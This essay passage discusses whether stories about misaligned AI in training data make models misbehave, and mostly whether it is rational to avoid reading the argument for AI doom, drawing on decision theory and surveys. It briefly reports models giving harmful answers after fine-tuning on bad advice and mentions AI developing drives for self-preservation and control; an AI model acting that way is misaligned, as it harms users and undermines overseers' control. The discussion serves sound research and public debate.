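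Alternatively, companies could label stories about harmful AI as bad examples and train the model not to draw on them. The model might then recognise similar stories that nobody had labelled. Website owners can also ask programs that collect training data to skip certain pages. One commenter on Turner's post thought that anyone who publishes discussions of misalignment should do this, but admitted that no method is foolproof. A program can ignore the request or find a copy of the page elsewhere.

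Adding accounts of well-behaved AI to the training data looks the most promising so far. Tice and colleagues generated about a billion tokens of these accounts for roughly $500, though their models lost two to four percentage points on average in tests of general ability. Also filtering out text about AI brought little extra benefit once the models had gone through later training. Many of the good accounts describe the bad option and explain why the AI rejected it, so models seem to benefit from reading about the danger if they also read about an AI that handles it well.

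None of this makes a model safe. Tice and colleagues' models improved much less from rewritten novels, such as one in which Huckleberry Finn has a loyal AI companion, than from documents close to the test questions, though Anthropic had more success with stories. After further training on bad medical or financial advice, all of Tice and colleagues' models, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs, began to give harmful answers on other subjects.

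Asking people to stop writing would be a much worse remedy. Nearly everyone, including novelists, would have to agree, and the existing texts would remain. In the discussion of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked Turner to say clearly that people should still discuss how AI might go wrong. Turner at first thought this too defensive, then added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He doubted that self-censorship could make a noticeable difference. Another commenter pointed out that if raw human text can produce dangerous models, developers need to know, and somebody has to write about dangerous models to tell them.

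Turner conceded that public discussion will do some harm if the effect is strong and most developers do nothing about it. Unlike despair or an attack on a laboratory, this harm comes through an AI system, and people can choose what the system is trained on without restricting what anyone else does. Sparing a person the distress of the doom argument would mean keeping it from her or changing how she hears it, whereas a company can drop an essay from its training data while everyone else goes on reading it. Some AI systems also search the web while they work and may find the essay there, so companies would have to prepare them for it in later training. A careless developer might do none of this, but making a few dozen developers take care would be far easier than silencing everyone who worries about AI.

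## When it is rational not to look into the argument

People can also choose not to read the doom argument. Kirsten, who writes the blog EA Lifestyles, defended this choice in *i don’t want to talk about ai*. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI.) She found it hard to imagine any good coming from looking into the risk, though she valued intellectual honesty and did not claim that the risk was small.

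### Kirsten's two branches

Kirsten considered two conclusions she might reach. She might come to believe that the world would end in ten years, which would be very depressing, especially if she could do little to help. She thought she could tolerate this, but it gave her little incentive to look into the argument. Or she might conclude that AI was not an important risk, which she expected to cause her social trouble because so many people around her took the risk seriously.

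She wrote that if she wanted only what was best for herself, she would memorise two or three sentences from a respected writer on AI risk and recite them whenever anyone asked, which would impress most of the people she talked to. Instead, she planned to tell the next person who asked at a New Year's Eve party that she had never really thought about it, and to offer them another drink.

Kirsten's premise, that people think clearly about a question only if they could live with every answer, seems too strong. Bad outcomes give someone a reason not to start an inquiry, but they bias the inquiry only if one outcome is worse than the other. A juror whose family will be furious whatever the verdict has a good reason to get out of jury service, but no reason to favour the prosecution. Kirsten's two outcomes would bias her in opposite directions, and these biases might partly cancel out, so her premise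 gives her more reason to avoid the inquiry than to expect that she would reason badly.

Commenters disagreed about how well she would reason. One urged her to look, because a sensible investigation would be much more likely to reach a gloomy conclusion if that conclusion was true. Another thought this assumed that her research ability would outweigh the social pressure on her. He compared it to telling a religious person to research the historical Jesus independently. That person may have no talent for history, and may know that they would lose all their friends if they reached the wrong answer. The first commenter replied that friends who accepted her having no view were very unlikely to drop her for having the wrong one.

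That is probably right about losing friends, but it understates the nuisance of disagreeing. If she says "I looked into it and I think you're wrong," she starts a debate when she could have ended the conversation by saying "I haven't looked into it." People who can't stop talking about doom are unlikely to stop because she disagrees.

Someone else thought a little reading would give her most of the benefit. He thought she would probably conclude, as he had after a great deal of reading, that AI had a fair chance of becoming very dangerous and that people were putting too little effort into making it safe. He also doubted that ignorance would keep her happy, since the subject would come up more every year. The headlines of September 2026 support that prediction. Another commenter wanted people to feel free to learn about the subject without changing their minds, and thought this freedom would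 make it easier to change them if they had reason to.

Kirsten left out the possibility that she would reach no conclusion. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes someone in Finland who joined a local effective altruism group, read material online, attended a virtual conference and took a course on AI safety, and still had no coherent opinion. An inquiry like that takes a lot of time, even if it brings neither dread nor disapproval.

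### What free information is worth

Kirsten's position seems to conflict with a result in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person never lowers her expected utility by collecting free information before she makes a decision. Utility measures how much she values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) credits the idea to an earlier unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

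Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain the proof by comparing it to taxation. Suppose the US government wants to maximize the country's total income after tax. It can impose one tax regime everywhere, or give each state whichever regime works best there. The second policy does at least as well in Alabama, at least as well in Alaska, and so on, so it does at least as well overall. Someone who decides before reading has to choose one act to cover everything she might have learned. If she reads first, she can choose the best act for each result, and she can always still do what she would have done anyway. In symbols, where *e* is a possible result of reading and *a* is an act she could choose,

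Σ *P*(*e*) × max EU(*a* given *e*) ≥ max EU(*a*).

The left side is what she expects if she reads first, and the right side is what she expects if she doesn't.

The proof assumes that she chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, both before and after reading. She must also update by conditionalization, which means that when she learns something, she adopts the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that it was true. Reading must not change the facts that determine how well her acts turn out. It must also take no time or money and have no other drawback for her.

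Suppose the woman with the unopened link gives the argument a 20% chance of being true. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that reading it will raise her estimate to 80%, and a 0.8 chance that reading it will lower her estimate to 5%. She could act on the argument, perhaps by giving up her weekends to campaign for a treaty. Acting takes away 2 units of utility in either case, and adds 4 if the argument is true.

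If she doesn't read, acting is worth 0.2 × 4 − 2 = −1.2, so she does nothing and gets 0. If she reads and ends up at 80%, acting is worth 0.8 × 4 − 2 = 1.2, so she acts. If she ends up at 5%, she does nothing and gets 0. She has a 20% chance of ending up at 80%, so reading is worth 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 to her.

All of that value comes from the chance that reading will change what she does. If acting returned 2.5 or less, it wouldn't be worth doing even at 80%, and reading would be worth nothing. So if Kirsten is right to worry that she could do little to help, that is discouraging and also removes her main reason to find out.

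### When the belief itself hurts

Economists use the term belief-based utility for well-being that depends directly on what a person believes, apart from what she does about it. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended the standard theory to people who feel emotions such as anxiety while they wait to learn an outcome. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviewed later work and concluded that such feelings can give people a reason to refuse information even when it is useful and free.

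*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an everyday case. You can read a crime novel or a biography, and you prefer the novel because you like suspense. If you first read a plot summary that names the villain, you will choose the biography and enjoy yourself less. Both choices are sensible, and the summary was free in the ordinary sense, but knowing the villain made the novel worth less to you. A parent who has read the doom argument might likewise enjoy a child's birthday less. If she counts that lost enjoyment against reading the argument, then reading it wasn't free, and her case doesn't refute Good's theorem.

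Whether dread gives her a reason to avoid the argument depends on how her dread varies with her estimate. Suppose it is proportional, at 5 units times her probability, so at her current 20% it is 1 unit. Reading has a 20% chance of raising her estimate to 80%, where her dread would be 4 units, and an 80% chance of lowering it to 5%, where her dread would be 0.25 units. Her expected dread after reading is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1 unit, the same as now. With proportional dread, this is always so, because a person who trusts her own reasoning has to expect her estimate after reading to be the same, on average, as it is now.

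But her dread might not be proportional to the probability. Perhaps she can put the matter out of her mind at 20% and lies awake only at 80%, which makes her worse off by 3. Suppose also that her friends will disapprove if she ends up at 5%, a loss of 0.5. The table adds these one at a time.

| What the sum includes | Amount added | Value of reading so far |
|---|---|---|
| A better decision about acting | 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 | +0.24 |
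| Dread that sets in only at 80% | −0.2 × 3 = −0.6 | −0.36 |
| Friends' disapproval if she ends at 5% | −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4 | −0.76 |
| A benefit of 10 to other people if she acts and the argument is true | 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 | +0.84 |

If she counts only her own interests, she is better off not reading. Either the dread or the disapproval alone would have been enough to deter her. The disapproval is milder, but it matters nearly as much because she is four times as likely to end at 5% as at 80%.

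Disapproval also depends on what her friends know about her. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that Good's guarantee fails in games, where a person's actions can change how likely the states of the world are. Kirsten's answer at the party is honest only while she hasn't thought about the subject. Once she has read the argument, her friends can ask what she thought of it, and she has to argue, lie or agree.

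Not reading suits someone who rarely thinks about AI better than someone who already worries about it, for whom reading can be the better choice. Suppose the woman's friends have upset her so much that she suffers 1 unit of dread at 20%, and only falling to 5% would relieve it. Her expected dread is then 1 if she doesn't read and 0.6 if she does. This reduction of 0.4 cancels out her friends' disapproval, leaving her with the 0.24. The Canadian Huntington's study fits this pattern, since the people left in doubt fared worst.

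The last row of the table adds the effects on other people. Not reading leaves her 0.76 better off but leaves other people 1.6 worse off. Kirsten seems to have recognized this, since she wrote that forming her own view might be very altruistic but that she couldn't bring herself to do it.

However, an altruist may not need to read either. If the woman cared about other people as much as herself, acting without reading would be worth 0.2 × 14 − 2 = 0.8 at her present 20%, with no dread or disapproval. That is almost as much as the 0.84 she gets from reading first. The near tie is an accident of the invented numbers, but a person can refuse to read about a risk and still act on it, as people do when they buy fire insurance without studying how houses burn.

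### Expecting to be persuaded

Feelings aside, the woman might also choose not to read the argument because she doesn't trust being convinced by it. It convinced both of her clever friends, and she expects that it would convince her too.

Yudkowsky's LessWrong essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains why her position is odd. Nobody can rationally expect evidence to make them more confident of something on average, because then they should already be more confident. If the woman were sure that reading the argument would raise her confidence from 20% to 80%, she should already be at 80%, unless she believed the argument would mislead her.

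If she should already be at 80%, avoiding the link protects her only from the details. If she thinks the argument would mislead her, she has what the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls epistemic learned helplessness. In his essay of that name, he imagines someone bringing him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age worked quite differently from what historians believe. He would rather not hear it. If the person insisted, he would nod, agree that it made complete sense, and refuse to change his mind. He knows that in such fields a false argument would sound as convincing to him as a true one, so being convinced is no evidence that the argument is true.

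The worked example assumed that the woman is a good judge. By her numbers, the argument would persuade her 80% of the time if it were true, but only 5% of the time if it were false. Very few people can judge that accurately when an argument has five steps and concerns machines that don't exist yet. Suppose a false version would persuade her 40% of the time. Being persuaded should then raise her probability only from 20% to about 33%, which isn't enough to make acting worthwhile, so reading the argument wouldn't improve her decision.

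Reading would be worse for her if she overestimated her own judgement. If she became 80% confident whenever the argument persuaded her, and acted on it, she would waste her weekends so often that reading would be worth −0.32, even without counting any dread. With these payoffs, she gains from reading only if a false argument would persuade her less than a fifth of the time. More generally, Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's proof assumes people are certain they will update correctly, and that someone who isn't certain of this can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information.

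Ahmed and Salow think that even a flawless reasoner can expect to be misled. In one example, a clock has one hand and no markings, and the hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. You can see where it points only to within one place either way. If it points at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those are even, so you will think the number is probably even. If it points at 52, you will think it is probably odd. You know before looking that a glance will mislead you about whether the number is odd or even, so you shouldn't look if you are about to bet on that. Some philosophers dispute this account of what you learn from the glance, but the lesson Ahmed and Salow draw is useful even if they are wrong about the clock. They think it is rational to look before acting only when looking makes what you do depend on the answer to your question. If the doom argument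 would persuade the woman whether or not it was true, then what she did would depend on whether she had opened the link, and not on whether AI was dangerous.

This is a respectable reason for caution, but it has limits. Alexander's policy is mainly a reason not to be persuaded by an argument. It is a reason not to read one only for people who doubt they could read it without being persuaded. If the woman distrusts Yudkowsky because clever arguments can mislead her, she should distrust rebuttals too, so she can't take reassurance from Barnett and his colleagues. A person who never lets a surprising argument persuade her will also miss the surprising ones that are true. One critic on LessWrong accepts that nobody can study every field closely and that this sort of helplessness is correct in some fields, but thinks it has become far too common.

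She could also become a better judge of the argument. Reading its best critics alongside it should make her less likely to accept a false version, and asking the friends to explain step three without notes might show her how much of their confidence came from each other rather than from the argument.

### Avoidance and other reasons for not reading

Many people who haven't read the doom argument aren't avoiding it. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein count someone as avoiding information only if they know it is available and would turn it down even if getting it took no time or money. That excludes a man who has never heard of the argument and a nurse who would read it if she had a spare hour. One could tell avoidance from lack of interest by offering to give the answer in a single sentence. Someone who finds AI boring would listen, but someone avoiding the answer would ask not to hear it.

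Deferring to experts differs from avoiding the subject, because a person who defers wants an answer and lets someone else work it out. Kirsten told her commenters that her default was to go by what mainstream AI experts outside her own circle seemed to think, and she noticed that they were becoming more concerned. This is a sensible policy for most subjects, and on this one it takes about ten minutes. But people who defer have to change their view when the experts do, and those who trust experts only while they are reassuring are avoiding the subject. Someone who took the median answer in AI Impacts' survey as their own should have gone from 5% to 10% when the latest round came out.

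Self-deception is harder to detect, especially in oneself. Arfini and Magnani (2021), in *Embodied Irrationality?*, try to separate it from avoidance that they consider rational. In what they call knowledge avoidance, a person declines a particular piece of information, knowing what it is about and how she would feel if she had it. For example, some people choose not to learn whether they carry the gene for a hereditary illness, and some expectant parents ask the doctor not to tell them the baby's sex. Wilful ignorance is broader, and means avoiding every situation in which one might learn something, even by accident. Arfini and Magnani think wilful ignorance, rather than knowledge avoidance, contributes to wishful thinking and self-deception. They regard knowledge avoidance as potentially rational because the emotional effect of information can be a reason not to acquire it.

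Their account fits a genetic test better than it fits the doom argument. A test gives one result, which a person can choose not to read. AI doom is a broad topic, and by the autumn of 2026 it was on the evening news. The woman can easily leave one link unopened, but to avoid the topic entirely she would have to stop watching the news, stop seeing her two friends, and change the subject at work. By then she would be wilfully ignorant. Someone who refuses a genetic test also knows the two possible results, but the woman has no idea what the third step of the argument is or how good it will seem.

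However, she can check whether she is deceiving herself. Leaving the link unopened gives her no new evidence, so her estimate should stay at 20%. If it has fallen to 5% a year later only because she has stopped thinking about the argument, she has fooled herself. She should also be able to admit that she is avoiding the argument because it might upset her. If she instead says that it is obviously science fiction, she is claiming to know that it is wrong without having looked into it.

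### The case for looking anyway

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, the LessWrong writer Ruby takes the opposite view to Kirsten's. He thinks doom is very likely, and wonders whether the chance that things go well is 3% or 5%. He compares the feeling to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone he loves has it, including his daughter, born the year before he wrote. Still, he refuses to adopt comforting falsehoods or deliberately distract himself. He asks whether someone who believes in doom but never thinks about it is any better off than someone who doesn't believe in it.

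His best argument is that the world is in danger largely because too many people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient for them, and he doesn't see how joining them could help. The worked example supports him. Each person who avoids the argument gains 0.76, and other people lose 1.6 as a result. If a million people were in the woman's position and shared the benefits of each other's actions equally, each would expect to be better off if everyone read the argument than if nobody did. But each would still be tempted to leave the reading to the others. Fishermen who overfish a lake have the same problem, and few people think it justifies overfishing.

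Ruby also thinks people overestimate how bad dread is. He says nearly every emotion is bearable, and people suffer more from fighting a feeling than from having it. He still enjoys meals, music and time with his daughter while he feels dread, and finds that it often recedes when he stops struggling against it. If the woman could learn to do this and cut her dread at 80% from 3 to 1, the dread would take only 0.2 off the value of reading. She would then gain slightly from reading, as long as she didn't also face her friends' disapproval.

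He doesn't want people to think about doom all day. There is probably some ideal amount of time to spend on it, and he suspects most people spend far too little. Since he expects to miss the ideal, he prefers to err by looking too much, which may hurt him a bit but might be good for the planet.

Some of Ruby's readers were unconvinced. One thought the guide sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals for believing in a high risk for as many hours a day as possible. That reader keeps doom third on their own list of things to care about, after job and family. Another had panic attacks for months after falling ill at about the same time as some alarming AI news. They survived the feeling, as Ruby would predict, but months of panic is a lot of harm to accept for being well informed.

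The guide also contains evidence for Alexander's side. Ruby admits he is tempted to raise his p(doom), because certainty about something terrible can be easier to live with than uncertainty. He adds that depression seems to make people's predictions gloomier. If so, a reader upset by the argument may become more convinced of it than the evidence justifies, which is the kind of faulty updating that can make free information harmful.

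Ruby wrote for people who already expect doom, so his advice doesn't automatically apply to the woman with the link. He objects to people who bend their beliefs to feel better, and she hasn't done that if she keeps her 20% and admits why she isn't reading. To show that she ought to look, he would have to argue that a 20% chance is enough to oblige her. That is plausible for many risks. If a parent heard there was a one-in-five chance that her son had a serious but treatable illness, she would be wrong to put off the doctor because she dreaded the result. But her obligation depends on the illness being treatable and on her being the one who has to make the appointment.

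The duty to look is therefore strongest for people who could make a consequential decision differently if they knew more. A senator about to vote on a bill to regulate AI should read the argument, however miserable its believers look. So should an engineer with a job offer from an AI company, since if the argument is sound, she would be helping to build something that will kill her. The woman with the link can vote and perhaps give some money, and she could reasonably do both based on her 20% estimate without reading the argument, so she has a much better excuse than the senator for not opening the link.

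## Whether people avoid the argument because of others' reactions

The woman with the link has a fairly good excuse for not opening it, but her example doesn't show how many people behave as she does, or whether friends like hers are the reason. Most of the research on people who would rather not know something is about their health.

### How often people choose not to know

When James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his own genome sequenced, he asked not to learn what it showed about APOE, the gene tested in the REVEAL trial, though probably not from a lack of curiosity about genes. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) pooled 92 studies and six sets of survey data, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries, and found that about 30% of people avoided medical information or said they were likely to.

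Avoidance was least common for diabetes, at 24%. It was 29% for cancer, 32% for HIV, and about 40% for Huntington's and Alzheimer's, two incurable brain diseases. People seem most likely to avoid bad news about diseases that doctors can do little to treat, but the ranking is uncertain because only three studies covered Alzheimer's, and their results are compatible with any rate from 2% to 81%.

The overall figure of 30% probably includes people who lacked the time or money to get the information, which isn't avoidance in Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein's strict sense. Offer and colleagues counted patients who never came back for the result of an HIV test, and some of those may have been unable to take another morning off work. People with health insurance, a job or a higher income avoided information slightly less, which suggests that expense and inconvenience explain part of the figure.

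The table lists some of the traits that Offer and colleagues compared with avoidance. A positive correlation means that people with more of the trait tended to avoid information more.

| Trait | Correlation with avoidance | Estimates pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting stigma | 0.36 | 3 |
| Confidence in managing one's health | −0.28 | 12 |
| Feeling overloaded with information | 0.26 | 12 |
| Trust in the medical system | −0.25 | 13 |
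| Fatalism | 0.20 | 12 |
| Anxiety | 0.14 | 19 |
| Seeing the disease as a threat | 0.00 | 19 |

Stigma is the most relevant of these because it involves other people, such as neighbours who might hear about a positive HIV test. It also has the largest correlation, at 0.36, but that figure comes from only 1,782 people and leaves 87% of the variation unexplained. How threatening people found the disease made no difference on average. Individual estimates ranged from −0.42 to 0.28, so perhaps some people see a doctor because they feel threatened, while others stay away for the same reason.

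Offer and colleagues examined 19 traits in all, and none of them was how upset other people looked.

People decline to learn things about their families as well as about illness. A cheap test of a hair from a child's head can settle whether a man is the father. *Uncertainty about paternity* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2024) reports interviews with 969 Germans and 1,002 Spaniards in their homes. On average, the Germans guessed that 10% of fathers in their country wrongly believed a child was theirs, and the Spaniards guessed 20%. Yet only 4% of fathers in each country had ordered a test. Among men without children, 38% of the Germans and 33% of the Spaniards said they would order one if they had a child.

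Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain this gap by anticipated regret, which they expect to grow as the possible bad news comes closer. A father can picture what he would lose, whereas a childless man has to imagine a three-year-old. A more ordinary explanation is that fathers were thinking of a particular woman whom they trusted. Saying that one would order a test also takes no effort. Many of the other 96% had probably never wondered, so they weren't avoiding the answer.

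The study does show that looking into something can strain relationships whatever the answer is. A paternity test may offend the mother even if it proves that the man is the father. A quarter of Spanish mothers said they would disapprove of a test or threaten divorce, compared with 13% of German mothers, and most of the childless men who wanted a test said they wouldn't tell their partner. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero also cite research on the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. More than half of the citizens who believed the Stasi had kept a file on them never read it after the archive opened. Some did not want to find out which friends or relatives had informed on them.

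People do avoid unwelcome information, sometimes partly because of other people. But none of the people discussed above had watched someone else read the file first, whereas the woman with the link has seen what happened to her friends.

### What a believer's reaction can show

Her friends' misery could put her off the argument in three ways. If she expects to react as they do, it shows her how the belief might make her feel. It is also evidence about whether the belief is true. Finally, it gives her an idea of who she would be associating with if she believed it, and who would laugh at her. These explanations lead to different predictions, and each implies that some reactions should make people more likely to look at the argument.

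If she avoids the argument because believing it would distress her, her friends' reactions should matter only if she thinks it might persuade her and that she would take it as badly as they did. Their distress should not deter a confident sceptic. She should also avoid the argument even if nobody would ever know she had read it. Calm believers should put her off less than despairing ones, and purposeful believers might even make the argument attractive. Offer and colleagues found less avoidance among people who felt able to manage their own health. A friend who has joined a campaign and sleeps well suggests that something can be done about AI doom, as it can about diabetes, while a friend who has given up suggests that little can be done, as with Huntington's disease.

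As evidence, fear can count for or against the argument. Suppose the woman starts at 20%, as in the earlier example, and a sensible friend reads the argument and becomes frightened. She thinks a sound argument would frighten him 60% of the time, and an unsound one 20% of the time. His fear should raise her estimate to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%.

Suppose instead that he breaks with his family and treats a single writer as infallible. If she thinks people are twice as likely to react this way to an unsound argument as to a sound one, her estimate should fall from 20% to 11%.

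This affects whether she should read the argument herself. At 20%, reading was worth 0.24 to her before counting any dread, because it might lead her to campaign for a treaty. Assuming she is as good a judge as she was in that example, reading is worth 0.63 if a frightened friend has moved her to 43%, but only 0.09 if a cultish one has moved her to 11%. At 43%, however, the argument is also more likely to persuade her and leave her with the dread. Once the dread is counted, reading would leave her 0.49 worse off, compared with 0.36 at 20%.

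(The second friend adds less evidence than the first if he caught his fear from him. He does still tell her something about how people take the news.)

Other people's calm is also evidence. In an experiment from the 1960s, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Most students who were alone went to report it. When the experimenters had two other people in the room ignore the smoke, most students stayed where they were. If the people around the woman carry on as usual, she may conclude that there is no fire.

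The people a belief associates someone with should matter mainly when others can find out about the belief. Since people can read the argument privately, fear of ridicule should stop them from asking about AI doom at work, or going to a meeting about it, more than it stops them from reading about it. The effect also depends on whose ridicule they fear, since in Kirsten's circle disbelief would have caused trouble. The people associated with a belief can also attract others to it. A psychotherapist who moved into AI safety admitted that part of the appeal was belonging to a group of very clever people working on what might be the most important problem in the world. The founder of PauseAI, by contrast, found that more people than ever thought he was a lunatic.

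In 2022, other people's despair led one newcomer on LessWrong to look more closely at the argument for AI doom. After a few months in the community, they were alarmed that so many people there seemed to have lost hope. They reasoned that when smarter people are scared, it is wise to be concerned even without fully understanding the danger, but also wise not to simply follow the crowd. So they listed nine assumptions that seemed to lie behind the despair and asked for the strongest case for it. They also counted other people's indifference as evidence against that case. If it were as strong as the pessimists thought, most intelligent researchers should have accepted it by then, and they evidently hadn't.

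One reader answered all nine points at length, and the newcomer ended up fully or mostly accepting six of them. Yudkowsky also replied, so brusquely that another reader called him rude. The newcomer agreed that he was rude but continued the discussion. However, the newcomer already belonged to the community and was confident enough to post. Someone who found the same despair repellent would probably have closed the page without telling anyone.

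### Fear and social pressure during the pandemic

In *Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic*, Siebenhaar, Köther and Alpers (2020) surveyed 1,059 people in Germany in March and April 2020. They asked how much distress people felt after getting information about the virus, and whether they avoided such information.

Distress was the strongest predictor of avoidance they measured, with a standardized coefficient of 0.33. Among people alike in age, general anxiety, trust in their sources and skill at finding health information, those who were one standard deviation more distressed by the news typically scored a third of a standard deviation higher on avoidance. Among people equally distressed by the news, those with more general anxiety avoided it slightly less.

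Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The Public's Risk Information Seeking and Avoidance in China*, surveyed parents, teachers and students through eight schools and universities in Wuhan, where the pandemic began, and kept 822 responses. They asked whether respondents' families and others who mattered to them expected them to find out about their risk. People who felt this expectation more strongly avoided information less (a correlation of −0.40) and were much more likely to say they would look for it (0.66). Liu and colleagues concluded that these expectations predicted both seeking and avoidance better than anything else in their model.

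Negative feelings made no difference to avoidance in Wuhan, unlike in Germany, perhaps because the two studies measured different feelings. Liu and colleagues asked how worried, scared or angry people felt about the virus, while Siebenhaar and colleagues asked how upset they felt after reading about it. People who fear a virus have a reason to read about how to avoid catching it, but if the reading upsets them, they have a reason to stop. The same difference might matter for AI. The woman may become curious if a friend says he is frightened of superintelligence, but may not if he says he wishes he had never read about it.

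The German survey supports one part of the cost explanation, that people tend to avoid information they themselves find distressing. It doesn't show that they avoid information after seeing it distress someone else. The Wuhan survey supports the idea that other people influence whether someone seeks information, but it suggests that social pressure usually encourages people to seek it. Four of its five questions about social pressure concerned what others expected, and the fifth concerned whether people the respondent admired sought information themselves. None covered how those people felt about what they found. If the woman's friends keep urging her to read the argument, the Wuhan result suggests that she is somewhat more likely to read it, however distressed they seem.

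Neither survey can separate cause from effect, because respondents answered all the questions at one time. People who avoid the news may find it more upsetting when they do see it, and people who read a great deal of it may assume that their families expect them to. Siebenhaar and colleagues also recruited some respondents through Facebook groups for sharing information about the virus, where people determined to avoid such information must have been rare.

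### Experts who don't know the argument

A survey of AI experts is perhaps the nearest equivalent for AI doom. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for step four of the doom argument, or had heard only the name.

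The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Field asked about "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it.

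This pattern would appear if sceptics were avoiding the argument, but there are other possible explanations. Reading about AI safety may make people worry, or worried people may read about it. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety, and most of those had come through a fellowship in the subject. They knew the terms and were worried, so they alone could account for much of the pattern. The pattern was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

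An expert can also know an idea without knowing its name. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some of them had evidently reached step four without knowing the term well.

Field also tested whether reading the argument changed experts' views. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random: a piece on alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future; an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies; or a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading. They were slightly more worried afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's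 piece the most convincing.

Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It is also weak evidence about avoidance, because everyone received a text whether or not they would have chosen to read it. An expert who knows nothing about step four but would happily read about it if sent a link hasn't been avoiding it.

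### How believers explain other people's indifference

People who accept the doom argument have many theories about why others won't look into it. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* gives more than a dozen, some of which concern other people's reactions. According to PauseAI, politicians and scientists fear being laughed at, and the AI researcher Jeff Clune recalled that it used to be "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. Newcomers also notice the believers' passion and jargon and conclude that they are a cult. PauseAI thinks this conclusion appeals to people partly because it is more comforting than believing the danger is real.

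The psychotherapist who moved into AI safety uses five invented characters, most of them at a technology conference, to explain why people dismiss the argument. One is a manager whose career depends on AI, and another is a scientist who learned as a child to deny whatever frightened him. A third can't picture how a catastrophe would happen. The other two react to other people. A young researcher drops the slides about extinction from her talk because the speakers before her sounded so confident. A software developer reads posts by an emotional doomer who has no doubts. The posts remind him of environmental activists he finds overwrought, and he stops taking such people seriously.

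The developer is the closest of these to the woman with the link, but he doesn't avoid the argument. He listens to a podcast about it that a friend recommends, but discounts what he hears because the worried host sounds terrified. If real people behave like him, they still hear the argument, but the believers' distress stops them from considering it fairly. That may be a more serious problem than avoidance, since he will now think that he has looked into it.

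Most of the other theories would apply even if everyone who believed the argument stayed calm. They include the ideas that people dislike thinking about death, feel powerless, and have mostly benefited from technology. According to PauseAI, Bengio said of the years when he was not concerned, "I didn't want to think too much about it", and explained that it was hard on his ego to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that staff at AI companies avoid learning too much because they could lose their salaries and shares. He also thought that the more people know about AI risk, the higher their p(doom).

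Another commenter replied that people who have never thought about a danger start with an estimate near zero, so learning anything about it can only raise that estimate. Their estimate won't necessarily keep rising as they learn more. He also doubted that anyone building AI could be unfamiliar with the arguments, since they have been public for decades and campaigners have shouted them at the companies. Field's results suggest that he was too confident about this, at least for academics. His point that AI safety organisations have budgets and incentives too is stronger.

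PauseAI's founder has more direct evidence that people avoid the argument. He says that he keeps meeting people who thank him, tell him he is right, and say they would rather not go into it because it sounds too bad to think about. These people know what the subject is and turn it down, which is avoidance in the strict sense. It seems to be the news that puts them off, and not the state of the man who brings it. (Some of them may just have wanted to get away from a campaigner. Kirsten planned to offer people a drink.)

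Theories like these are hard to refute because they can treat any objection as a symptom. If someone says the argument is weak, PauseAI can call that denial. Valentine's theory similarly traces believers' gloom back to infancy. Either explanation might be right about particular people, but neither shows whether the danger is real.

### Disbelief, boredom and failed prophecies

Perhaps most people who don't engage with the argument just think it is wrong. *Why They Disagree* gives this some support. It uses language models to compare the reasons behind opposing conclusions about existential risk, drawing on 209 conclusions from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast (106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral). The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now and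 that human extinction is unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

This looks like an ordinary disagreement about the future, which needs no psychological explanation. However, *Why They Disagree* analyses only the reasons people give, which may not be their real reasons. Podcast guests have also looked into the subject, or at least have opinions about it, whereas someone who has never heard of the argument's third step can't be rejecting it because of a different forecast.

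She might reject the conclusion anyway because she has heard others like it. PauseAI concedes that many people have predicted the end of the world and that all have been wrong so far. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to report a correct prediction, but it is still reasonable not to study every such prediction in detail. One LessWrong reader who had looked at the arguments for AI doom found them fairly convincing and had no answer to them, but still couldn't take the conclusion seriously because it sounded like science fiction.

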